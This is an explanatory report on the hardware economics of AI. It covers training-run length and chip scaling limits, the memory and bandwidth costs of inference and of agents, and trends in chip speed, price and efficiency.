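Most of the growth in training compute has probably come from using more chips, but runs have also lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI argues that a run of more than about nine months makes little economic sense, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a developer who started later could overtake it. Frontier runs should reach that length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, annual growth in compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips or improved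 them faster than before.

### Most research computing goes to experiments

Developers need far more computing than their final training runs use. Most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research, and other developers show the same pattern, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI compared the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on research computing that year with its own estimates of what the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5 cost.

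A rough check using different numbers supports this. OpenAI's computing stock grew from the equivalent of about 103,000 H100 chips to 386,000 during 2024. The midpoint of those figures, at 35% utilisation, could have supplied about 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 2% of that. The estimate is inferred from test scores, but even if it is five times too low, the run would have taken only an eighth of OpenAI's capacity. More than half of that capacity went to research.

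According to Reflection's account of building Beam, its researchers tested each proposed change to the training recipe or data mix on a series of models with between 300 million and 6 billion active parameters before adopting it. For each model, they calculated how much more computation the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. They ignored gains below 5%, which could have been chance, and kept a change only if it helped reliably across model sizes. Every proposed change therefore required several training runs, and many proposals presumably failed.

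The expense makes sense because a flaw in the recipe could waste months of work by 100,000 chips. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made much the same point in a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, saying that a developer wants to be sure the algorithm is right before committing to a large run.

### Why adding chips stops helping

Doubling the number of chips can halve the training time up to a point, but as developers add chips, the chips have to exchange more data relative to the arithmetic each one does.

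The simplest way to divide the work is to give many groups of chips their own copy of the model and different text to process. After each batch of text, the groups combine their results, update the parameters and start on the next batch. If the batch stays the same size, doubling the number of groups halves the arithmetic each group has to do. But each group still has to receive about two numbers for every parameter, however little text it has processed, so with enough groups, exchanging these numbers takes longer than the arithmetic.

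Developers can also split up the model, giving each chip a piece of every large multiplication. Halving all three dimensions of a multiplication leaves a chip with an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data to move. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that when an H100 multiplies square tables of 8-bit numbers, the tables must be about 900 rows by 900 columns to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. With much smaller tables, the circuits are idle while data arrives from memory. Putting different layers on different chips avoids shrinking the multiplications, but chips with later layers may have to wait for those with earlier layers to finish.

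Bigger batches would give more chips something to do, but they help less and less. Each batch gives an estimate of how the parameters should change, and more text makes the estimate more accurate. Once it is accurate enough, further text adds little. In a model of this effect by Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, a batch of size b achieves this fraction of the greatest improvement possible in one update:

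1 / (1 + b_noise / b)

Here b_noise, the critical batch size, depends on how much the estimate varies from one batch to another. A batch of the critical size gives half the possible improvement per update, and one four times as large gives 80%. Using four times as many chips would therefore give only 1.6 times the progress per update.

The updates must happen one after another because each starts from the parameters the last one produced. Beam's batches were about 50 million tokens early in training. If they stayed that size, pretraining took about 470,000 updates of four seconds each. Even with unlimited chips, an update can't take less time than signals need to pass through all the layers and back.

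Breakdowns also become more frequent as the number of chips grows. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. With 100,000 equally reliable chips, there would be one every half hour. Developers save their progress regularly and keep spare machines ready. Reflection used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack for Beam's main job, partly so that the others could replace any that failed. By the end of pretraining, about 92% of the run's time was productive.

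Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined the limits on data movement, batch size and signal delays in a mathematical model of a three-month run. With the H100s and networks of 2024, utilisation would start to fall at about 10^28 FLOP. Faster connections between machines could raise that to about 10^30. At about 10^31, the delays alone would make the run impossible. The researchers assumed that work was spread perfectly evenly across the model's experts and left out some of the data traffic, so real runs could reach these limits earlier. If they work, much larger batches or models with fewer and wider layers would raise the limits.

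A training run of 10^28 FLOP would be about ten times the largest so far, down from about a hundred times in 2024. The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents and could do about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in three months at 35% utilisation. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million by January 2028, enough to reach 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how linked sites could support runs several times larger than that.

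The networks have improved mainly within racks. High-speed links now connect 72 chips in a rack, compared with the usual eight in an H100 server, and this should raise the limit. But data moved between Beam's racks at 400 gigabits a second per chip, about the same as in a typical H100 cluster, although each chip calculates more than twice as fast as an H100. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because the chips generating attempts don't need to combine their results after every batch. They only need a fresh copy of the parameters from time to time, and getting one took 12 seconds for Beam.

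## Why running a trained model takes so much hardware

An Nvidia H200 can do arithmetic fast enough to process about 14,000 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model. When it generates an answer for one person, it produces at most 69 tokens a second, because it has to read the whole model from memory for every token. Serving many people at once recovers much of the lost speed, but each person's text also takes up memory, and two agents working with long inputs can fill the chip's memory.

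### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference consists of prefill, in which the chip processes the prompt, and decode, in which it generates the answer. The speed of prefill depends mainly on how fast the chip can do arithmetic, because all the prompt's tokens share one pass through the parameters. Decode requires another pass for each new token, so its speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth.

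Prefill is much like training, and chips built for training do it well, but they are poorly suited to decode. Ma and Patterson wrote in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (January 2026) that nobody had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for running language models. Earlier inference chips were mostly scaled-down versions of training systems.

For each new token, the chip has to read all the parameters and every user's KV cache. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the shortest possible time for this:

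time per token = (parameter bytes + users × cache bytes per user) ÷ memory bandwidth

Every user gets one token in that time. As long as the caches are small compared with the model, an extra user costs almost nothing, because the chip has to read the parameters anyway. But the arithmetic grows with each user:

arithmetic time = 2 × parameters × users ÷ FLOP/s

With enough users, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the parameters. The two times are equal at this number of users:

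break-even users = FLOP/s × bytes per parameter ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

The number of users at which arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters from memory doesn't depend on the size of the model. It doesn't depend on the number of chips either, since adding chips raises arithmetic speed and bandwidth together. The textbook puts this threshold at 240 users for Google's TPU v5e with 16-bit numbers, and the blog post *How fast can an LLM go?* puts it at 295 for H100s with 8-bit numbers. A single prompt of a few hundred tokens reaches the same threshold, because its tokens share each pass through the parameters just as users do.

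The cache doesn't benefit from sharing in this way, because each user has a separate one. Serving more users therefore means reading more cache, and the chip does only a few operations on each byte it reads. Memory bandwidth nearly always limits this part of the work, however many people the chip serves.

### One model on one chip

Meta's Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, is a convenient example because its figures are public, unlike those of the leading closed models. However, its design is old and simple, and uses all its parameters for every token. At 8 bits each, the parameters fill 70 gigabytes. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H200 with 141 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second. The H200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, the same as the H100.

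For short texts, where the cache hardly matters, the formulas give these results:

- Reading the parameters takes 70 ÷ 4,800 = 0.0146 seconds, so a single user gets at most 69 tokens a second.
- The arithmetic for that user's token takes only 0.00007 seconds.
- The chip breaks even at 1,979 ÷ (2 × 4.8), or about 206 users.

Whether 206 users fit depends on the size of their caches. For every token, each layer of the model stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. Later tokens use the key to work out how relevant the earlier token is to them, and the value to take information from it. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own keys and values or a set it shares with other heads. The space needed is:

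cache bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

According to the textbook How To Scale Your Model, Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads, and each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the cache takes up 327,680 bytes per token. A text of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, would take up less than half a megabyte on disk, but its cache takes up 33 gigabytes. The H200 has 71 gigabytes left after storing the model, which is enough for two users with texts of that length.

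The table shows how many users fit at different lengths and how many tokens the chip can then write in total. These figures hold if the chip reaches its rated speeds and needs no memory for anything else.

| Tokens per user | Cache per user | Users who fit | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.33 GB | 216 | about 7,200 |
| 8,000 | 2.6 GB | 27 | about 920 |
| 25,000 | 8.2 GB | 8 | about 280 |
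| 100,000 | 33 GB | 2 | about 70 |

In every row, each user gets about 34 tokens a second, because the memory is nearly full and the chip takes about 29 milliseconds to read all of it. The total falls a hundredfold because fewer people share each pass. Even in the first row, where the chip has passed its break-even point, the arithmetic units are busy only about half the time, because the chip spends the other half reading caches. In the last row they are busy less than 3% of the time.

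The first row also shows why faster answers take more hardware. A user who has the chip to themselves gets 69 tokens a second, about twice the speed of someone sharing it with 215 others, but takes up 216 times as much of the chip.

Long prompts are also slow to process. Passing 100,000 tokens through the parameters takes the H200 at least 7 seconds of arithmetic. Comparing each token with all the earlier ones nearly doubles that time.

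Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, argue that the usual way of analysing chips misses the problem in the last row because it covers only arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. A chip can also run out of memory, and its operator then has to buy more chips to hold the caches, even though the arithmetic units on the existing ones are mostly idle.

Spreading the model over several chips helps a little, since they need only one copy of the parameters between them. Eight H200s could hold Llama 3 70B and serve 32 users with 100,000 tokens each, which is four users per chip instead of two. But the chips then have to exchange results at every layer. Ma and Patterson point out that messages during decode are small and frequent, so the delay before each one arrives matters more than how much data the network can carry. When Epoch AI fitted its formulas to real tests of Kimi, it had to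 add a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. Such a delay would limit each user to 200 passes through the model per second, no matter how fast the memory was.

### What newer designs change

Llama 3 70B already has a smaller cache than older models because its attention heads, which use information from earlier tokens, share keys and values. It has 64 of these heads, and each group of eight shares one set. Without this sharing, a 100,000-token cache would take 262 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of two H200s.

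*How To Scale Your Model* calculates the effect for the older Llama 2 13B, which has no such sharing. Eight TPU v5e chips have enough memory for about 16 users with 8,192 tokens each, and could write at most about 790 tokens a second. With the same chips and model parameters but a cache a fifth of the size, 64 users would fit and the limit would rise to about 3,760 tokens a second.

Kimi K2.6 shrinks the cache further with multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed list of numbers per token in each layer instead of separate keys and values. Its cache for 8,000 tokens is about 280 megabytes, according to Epoch AI, compared with 2.6 gigabytes for Llama 3 70B. Some of the difference comes from storing the numbers at 8 bits instead of 16, but the cache would still be nearly five times smaller at equal precision. Using the compressed version takes about three times as much arithmetic,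 which is usually worthwhile because the chips have spare computing capacity during decode.

Kimi has 14 times as many parameters as Llama 3 70B, yet it can serve more users at once when their texts are long. With Kimi stored at half a byte per parameter, the same eight H200s could also hold the caches for about 178 users at 100,000 tokens each. With Llama, they could hold the caches for only 32 users, or 64 if Llama's cache were also stored at 8 bits.

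Kimi's mixture-of-experts design uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, so it needs less than half as much arithmetic per token as Llama, apart from the work on the cache. But the chips still have to store all trillion parameters, and with many users they have to read nearly all of them at each step. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), from a personal blog, gives two formulas, in which reading time depends on the total number of parameters and calculation time depends on the number used for each token.

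The break-even number of users therefore rises by the ratio of total to active parameters. DeepSeek V3 has roughly 700 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion per token, a ratio of 19. On H200s with 8-bit parameters, DeepSeek V3 would need about 3,900 users to keep the arithmetic units busy, compared with 206 for Llama. Arithmetic on the caches would lower this number somewhat, especially with long texts.

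With only one user, the chips can skip the experts that the router hasn't picked. Kimi's active parameters fill 16 gigabytes, so reading them takes a thirtieth of the time needed to read the whole model. Epoch AI estimates that this saving ends at around 100 users, because their tokens together need nearly every expert. A company running its own copy for a hundred employees therefore reads almost as many parameters at each step as a provider serving thousands of people, but generates far fewer tokens, so mixture-of-experts models are cheapest per token for operators with heavy traffic.

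Developers have other ways to shrink the cache. They can limit some layers to recent tokens, so those layers don't need to store older ones. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 replaces the usual cache in many layers with a summary that stays the same size however long the text gets. How To Scale Your Model estimates that the various methods together can make a cache more than ten times smaller, leaving aside any loss of quality.

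But models are also getting bigger. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2.6. According to the SemiAnalysis article *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), K3 doesn't fit on a standard server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, each of which has more memory than an H200.

### Using the idle time

An operator can run prefill and decode together because prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs bandwidth. In a technique called chunked prefill, the chip's arithmetic units process part of one user's prompt while the chip reads parameters to write other users' answers. In Epoch AI's idealised model of a 72-chip rack serving Kimi, one batch's prompts overlap with another batch's answers, so the total time is close to that of the arithmetic or the memory reads, whichever takes longer.

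Many operators instead put prefill and decode on separate machines. If one machine does both, a long prompt can delay other users' answers. Separating them also lets the operator choose the number and arrangement of chips for each job. But the prefill machine then has to send the finished cache to the decode machine. Over a link of 400 gigabits a second, sending Llama 3 70B's 33-gigabyte cache would take about two-thirds of a second. Kimi's cache for the same length of text is 3.5 gigabytes and would take less than a tenth of a second.

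Speculative decoding is another way to use spare arithmetic capacity. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, much as it would read a prompt. The large model accepts the guesses that match what it would have written, up to the first mistake, so each pass can produce several tokens instead of one. Epoch AI reports that the best versions triple decode speed for a given number of users but raise total output only by a factor of 1.6 to 2, because prefill doesn't get any faster. Once arithmetic becomes the limit, speculative decoding no longer helps, because the extra checking competes with other work.

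Operators also have to choose between total output and how long each person waits. In one test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model, engineers changed the scheduling so that new prompts interrupted answers less often. Quilici and colleagues report that output rose by 141% and the longest pauses between tokens almost disappeared. But the typical wait for an answer to begin grew from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

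### Why agents need so much more

A chatbot user usually makes one request and then reads the answer. An agent may need dozens of requests for one task, and it generally sends the task's whole history with each one. Zhao and Liu cite an average of 20 to 30 exchanges per task. In coding, the input can quickly grow to 300,000 tokens, and in some cases to more than a million.

To measure this, SemiAnalysis recorded its own staff using coding agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Code. By August 2026 it had collected more than 8,000 sessions, with 3.4 million requests and 610 billion tokens, at a cost of over $3 million. Quilici and colleagues turned 393 of the sessions into a public benchmark. The median request had 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output. At that length, the H200 in the example above would have room for one user of Llama 3 70B.

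The staff of a chip research firm are probably heavier users than most, and Claude Code adds more of its own instructions than some other tools do. Quilici and colleagues still consider the sessions fairly representative because so much of the world's agentic coding goes through Claude Code. Even if ordinary users' inputs are a third as long, they are still several times longer than the 8,000 tokens analysts often assume for a chat.

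**Reusing text.** Recomputing the history for every request would be very wasteful. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and adds 5,000 tokens between each of 25 requests. The last request is 140,000 tokens long, and the 25 requests total 2 million tokens. If the operator keeps the cache between requests, the chips process each token only once, for a total of 140,000, or about a fourteenth as many.

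In the SemiAnalysis sessions, more than 95% of the input was text that the operator could have kept in a cache. Caching saves a lot of arithmetic, but the chips still have to read the whole cache for every token they write. The operator also has to store the cache while the agent waits for a tool, such as a program that tests its code. The typical gap between requests was 3.8 seconds, but about a tenth lasted more than a minute. Anthropic keeps cached text for five minutes by default.

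Extra memory is therefore especially valuable for agents. Nvidia's B300 has about 50% more memory than the B200, but in tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an eight-chip B300 server had room for nearly twice as much cache (about 43 million tokens, compared with 22 million) because the parameters took up the same space on both. With 384 agent sessions running at once on the B300s, 91% of the input was already in their high-bandwidth memory. With about half as many sessions on the B200s, 73% was there and nearly 20% was in the server's ordinary memory, which is much slower but cheaper.

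Moving caches to ordinary memory and back is still much faster than recomputing them. In one test, AMD's software reloaded the cache for 32,000 tokens in 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took about 2.5 seconds.

**Subagents.** An agent can hand parts of a task to other agents, called subagents, which often work at the same time. About 44% of the benchmark sessions included at least one subagent, and a typical subagent finished in a little over two minutes. Subagents usually start with fresh inputs, so they can't reuse much of the main agent's cache. They also tend to arrive in bursts, so the operator has to either keep spare capacity or throw out another agent's cache and recompute it later.

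Many models now write a long chain of thought before answering, which uses the slower phase of inference. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this multiplies the number of tokens a model writes for each question. At 34 tokens a second, the H200 would take nearly five minutes to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and those tokens would add 3.3 gigabytes to the cache of Llama 3 70B. Ma and Patterson list memory capacity and memory bandwidth, rather than arithmetic speed, as the main hardware limits for reasoning models.

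Agents also need ordinary processors (CPUs) to run their tools, turn text into tokens and decide which machine should handle each request. Some of these jobs are trivial for a chatbot but demanding for an agent. For example, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, a widely used program, once converted the entire history into tokens again for every request. When engineers changed it to convert only the new part, the average time fell from 185 milliseconds to 11.

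Choosing the right machine matters even more, because a machine that doesn't hold an agent's cache has to recompute everything. In one test with the open model MiniMax M3, poor routing cut the share of reused text from a possible 96% to 29%, and the chips produced only 60% as much as in a simpler arrangement. A faster AI chip wouldn't fix either problem.

Use of agents is growing quickly, at least among the people who build them. As of October 2026, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use, at the prices outside customers pay, had been doubling about every month, according to Emberson in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. These researchers have unusually easy access to the models, so their use can't be a guide to the whole economy. But OpenAI's business customers have also shifted toward agents, and in April 2026 they began spending more on them than on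 ChatGPT, according to Quilici and colleagues.

### Could the world's chips meet the demand?

In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI used the same kind of arithmetic to estimate how much text the world's newest chips could produce. It assumed that every Nvidia GB200 and GB300 sold by the end of 2025, about 1.9 million and 1.5 million chips respectively, ran only Kimi K2.6. Together these chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate left out Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and older Nvidia chips. Epoch AI also required every user to get at least 35 tokens a second, about the slowest speed people seem to find acceptable.

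For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the calculation went as follows:

1. On a rack of 72 GB200s, each request needs about 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. Moving data takes 869 milliseconds for the whole group of users, mostly to read the parameters 1,000 times, plus half a millisecond per user.
2. With chunked prefill, the rack can do both at once. Up to about 870 users, moving data takes longer, and adding users increases the total output. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit. With 25,000 tokens of input, the limit comes at only 130 users, because comparing tokens takes much more arithmetic in long prompts.
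3. After adding speculative decoding, Epoch AI estimated that a rack could write a little over 600,000 tokens a second in ideal conditions.
4. Adjusting for the speeds that chips reached in real tests brought this down to about 400,000.
5. Multiplying by 27,000 racks of GB200s, and doing the same for 21,000 racks of GB300s, gave about 20 billion tokens a second.

The same method gave 6 billion output tokens a second with 25,000 tokens of input, and 500 million with 128,000.

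Epoch AI compared these figures with several rough measures of demand. Google had said it processed 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, and the research group Exponential View estimated about 5 billion for all providers. Another estimate covered only software engineers. Meta's 85,000 employees had used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or around a million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers reportedly had a budget of $300 a day, enough to buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi. If the world's roughly 14 million engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as these employees, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

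Epoch AI concluded that the chips could handle all current use with short or medium inputs but would struggle to serve that many engineers with long ones. Because demand was growing about three times as fast as supply, it thought a shortage was probably near, especially for agents.

The comparison with current use probably understates how much capacity there was. Epoch AI thinks Google's figure includes input tokens, and the worldwide estimate probably does too, but the capacity figures count only output. To write 500 million tokens a second in the longest setting, the chips would also have to read 64 billion a second. They could therefore handle about 13 times the worldwide traffic when input and output are both counted. If demand kept growing tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, demand would catch up in nearly two and a half years.

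Other assumptions make the surplus look too large. Companies use many of their chips for research and training, and Epoch AI guesses that leading closed models such as GPT-5.5 are considerably bigger than Kimi. Demand also varies during the day, and a company that runs short can't easily use a competitor's idle chips. Anthropic had already lowered usage limits at busy times and encouraged customers to use its models at quieter times, so at least one major provider was short of capacity.

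For agents, the weakest assumption is that the chips read every prompt from scratch. Epoch AI treated each request as a separate exchange to keep the model simple. Under that assumption, reading a prompt of 128,000 tokens takes up most of the chips' time. If 95% of the text were already in a cache, as in the SemiAnalysis sessions, Epoch AI's formulas imply that reading the prompt would take roughly a tenth of the arithmetic. The chips could then probably write several times as many tokens as the estimate of 500 million, provided that the operators had enough memory to keep the caches. The estimate of demand from Apple's budget prices 80% of the input as cached text, so the two estimates being compared treat caching differently.

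The exercise gives good reason to think that long inputs can turn a surplus of computing capacity into a shortage. It can't show when a shortage would happen, because the timing depends too much on how large the models are and how much text agents reuse.

In a later Epoch AI study, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents future chips could run. They started with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027 and worked out how many chips manufacturers could build with that memory. They found that the computing power produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models of October 2026, or billions using cheaper ones. Even the lower numbers could mean more hours of work than all US knowledge workers do now. Delays in building data centres could leave some of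 those chips temporarily unused.

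## How fast chips improve

The amount of AI the world can run depends on both how many chips manufacturers make and how much each chip can do. According to Epoch AI, arithmetic speed per chip has grown about 60% a year since 2015, or roughly a hundredfold in a decade. Smaller transistors explain only part of that growth. Much of the rest came from building circuits for one kind of calculation and using numbers with fewer bits, and designers have already made most of the gains possible from those two changes.

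### Smaller transistors

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a chip calculates by turning billions of them on and off. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he forecast that it would double every two years instead. This pattern, known as Moore's law, describes what the industry has achieved, and nothing in physics guarantees it.

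For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power a transistor uses for switching is roughly:

power = capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency

Capacitance is the charge that a transistor and its wires hold per volt. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its old size, so that twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value, voltage can fall by the same factor, and the transistors can switch 1.4 times as often. Each transistor then uses about half as much power (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5). The new chip has twice as many transistors, all of them faster, and produces no more heat than the old one.

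This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s because voltages stopped falling. A transistor that turns on at a lower voltage leaks more current when off, about ten times as much for each tenth of a volt. Supply voltages had dropped from 5 volts to around 1 and have fallen only a few tenths of a volt since. Without a lower voltage, the same shrink leaves each transistor using as much power as before, so twice as many of them produce twice the heat. Manufacturers responded by holding the frequency down. Intel sold a 3.8-gigahertz processor in 2004, and the H100 runs at less than 2 gigahertz.

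Doubling the number of transistors in this way raises a chip's power draw by about 40%, even at a constant frequency. Nvidia's P100, its leading AI chip of 2016, drew up to 300 watts. The GB300 draws up to 1,400 watts, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*.

Moore's law has slowed too. The P100 had 15.3 billion transistors and the H100, six years later, had 80 billion. That is about five times as many, whereas doubling every two years would have produced eight times as many. The B200 of 2024 has 208 billion, but Nvidia reached that number by joining two pieces of silicon, each with only 30% more transistors than an H100. It could hardly have made a single piece much larger, because the H100 is already close to the largest area a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure.

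### Circuits for matrix arithmetic

Between the P100 and the H100, the speed of 16-bit arithmetic rose 47-fold, from 21 trillion to 989 trillion operations a second. The extra transistors and a slightly higher frequency explain a factor of about 6.5. Most of the remaining factor of seven came from tensor cores, circuits that multiply small tables of numbers in one step. Nvidia introduced them in 2017 with the V100, which did 16-bit arithmetic six times as fast as the P100 at the same maximum power.

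A processor uses energy to fetch each instruction, work out what it means and collect the numbers it applies to. Tensor cores save energy by spreading this overhead over dozens of multiplications and additions done with a single instruction. In a 2023 talk at the Hot Chips conference, Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, put the overhead for a single 16-bit multiplication and addition at about 20 times the energy of the arithmetic. For a tensor-core instruction, it was 22% of the energy of the arithmetic. Removing the remaining overhead would therefore save less than a fifth of the instruction's total energy, so there is little left to gain from this source.

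Dally also broke down the thousandfold speedup that Nvidia claims for its chips over the previous ten years. Shorter numbers contributed a factor of 16, more complex instructions 12.5, smaller transistors 2.5 and sparsity 2. These are Nvidia's own figures, and the split depends partly on how gains are classified, since the tensor cores that run the complex instructions are themselves made of extra transistors. The sparsity factor applies only to some models. Still, a factor of 2.5 from better manufacturing is small for a decade in which the industry spent hundreds of billions of dollars on new factories.

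### Shorter numbers

AI chips mainly used 32-bit numbers in the early 2010s, and now use 16, 8 or 4 bits. A multiplication circuit works much like long multiplication on paper, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. Shorter numbers also take less memory and less time to read. Neural networks can work with less precise numbers because each result is a sum of thousands of terms, and the rounding errors largely cancel out.

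Four bits allow only 16 patterns. The usual 4-bit format can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, plus their negatives. Nvidia's version covers a wider range by giving every group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scaling factor, which raises the average storage to 4.5 bits per number.

Epoch AI judges that there is little or no room to go below 4 bits. A 2-bit number can take only four values. Going lower may still be possible. In 2024, Microsoft researchers trained language models, called BitNet, whose parameters could only be −1, 0 or 1, but these models still used 8-bit numbers for the data passing between layers. Even if 1-bit arithmetic worked perfectly, the number of bits could be halved only twice more, after three halvings from 32 to 4.

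Recent chips have relied heavily on lower-precision arithmetic for their gains. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* shows 4-bit speed rising by half from the B200 to the B300, while 8-bit and 16-bit speeds stayed the same. The GB300 does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations a second as the H100 but uses twice the power, so it does only 25% more of them per watt. At 4 bits, the GB300 does nearly four times as many operations per watt as the H100 does at 8 bits. An operator whose models already run at 4 bits can't expect a similar jump from the next generation of chips.

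Training still has some room to move to lower-precision numbers. DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely with 8-bit numbers in 2024, but many developers have stayed with 16-bit numbers because small errors in the updates can build up over a long training run.

### Per chip, per dollar and per watt

The table gives Epoch AI's growth rates, with doubling times worked out from them where necessary.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
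|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip, since 2015 | 60% | 1.5 years |
| Speed per chip, 16-bit numbers, no tensor cores | 36% | 2.3 years |
| Speed per dollar, since the early 2010s | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Speed per dollar of chips actually bought, since 2023 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Speed per watt | 29% or 40% | 2.7 or 2.1 years |

The second row comes from *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024). Another analysis by Epoch AI found that raw operations grew only about 20% a year, so the figure evidently depends on which chips are included. None of the rates comes close to the fivefold annual growth in the computation used for frontier training runs, so developers have to make up the difference by using more chips for longer.

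Epoch AI's chip overview gives two inconsistent figures for how fast energy efficiency improves, 40% a year and a doubling every 2.7 years. Growth of 40% a year means doubling in about 2.1 years, while doubling every 2.7 years means growth of about 29% a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) paired the 40% with a doubling time of two years, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* also gives roughly 40%. The description of Epoch AI's hardware database, which covers more than 180 chips, includes no efficiency trend that would show which figure is right.

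The 2.7-year figure may be a mistake, but it fits recent chips better. In the overview's example, the B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did four years earlier, an improvement of 32% a year. The 40% figure has more support as a long-run average, but 30% is probably closer for the last few generations.

**The P100 and the H100.** The H100 cost six times as much as the P100 but did 17 times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI. At the long-run rate, the six years between them should have brought only a fivefold gain. Part of the difference comes from number formats. These figures imply that the H100 is about 100 times as fast, but it is only 47 times as fast on 16-bit numbers, so the comparison seems to count a shorter format on the newer chip. On equal formats, the gain per dollar would be about eightfold.

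The starting point explains much of the rest. The P100 was Nvidia's last leading AI chip without tensor cores, so the comparison includes the full one-time jump from adding them. A comparison starting a year later, with the V100, would have shown much slower progress.

Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year after inflation, but the gains have been uneven. Epoch AI found almost no improvement until mid-2024, then a rough doubling as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200 and GB300.

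The price of computing depends on profit margins as well as engineering. According to Epoch AI's figures for the last quarter of 2025, a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300s bought 2.3 times as much performance as a dollar spent on its H100s or H200s. The same dollar bought 4.4 times as much with Amazon's Trainium2 and 5.9 times as much with Google's TPU v6e, although neither chip is faster than a GB300. Most of the difference is probably because Amazon and Google design their own chips and so avoid paying Nvidia's margin. Stronger competition could therefore make computing cheaper even if chips stopped improving.

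### The memory wall

Arithmetic speed has improved much faster than memory speed, a gap computer scientists have called the memory wall since the 1990s. In *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), Amir Gholami and colleagues found that over twenty years, the arithmetic speed of leading server chips grew threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth grew only 1.6-fold every two years.

A chip can do multiplications anywhere it has room for the transistors, but data from separate memory has to come in through a limited number of connections, and each transfer takes far more energy than a multiplication. High-bandwidth memory, which connects to the processor through thousands of short wires, has slowed the growth of the gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth, but the gap is still growing.

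The next table is based on each chip's fastest widely used format. The last column applies the break-even formula for inference to show how many people a chip must serve at once before arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters.

| Chip | Format | Trillion operations per second | Memory bandwidth, TB per second | Break-even users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 16-bit | 21 | 0.73 | 29 |
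| A100 (2020) | 8-bit | 624 | 1.9 | 161 |
| H100 (2022) | 8-bit | 1,979 | 3.35 | 295 |
| GB300 (2025) | 4-bit | 15,000 | 8 | 469 |

Arithmetic speed grew about 700-fold over these nine years, while bandwidth grew only 11-fold. The break-even point rose only 16-fold because numbers also got shorter, and a 4-bit parameter takes a quarter as long to read as a 16-bit one.

The most recent step, from the H100 to the GB300, is more encouraging because the gap between arithmetic speed and memory speed hardly widened. Arithmetic in the same 8-bit format became 2.5 times as fast, and memory became 2.4 times as fast. Nvidia also increased the memory per chip from 80 to 278 gigabytes. Faster and larger memory suits inference, which has become a large part of the work, especially inference for agents.

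### Measuring useful work

A chip's rated speed is a poor guide to how much agentic work it can do. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that in Li's Inference Performance Index of November 2026, one GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on agentic work, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high.

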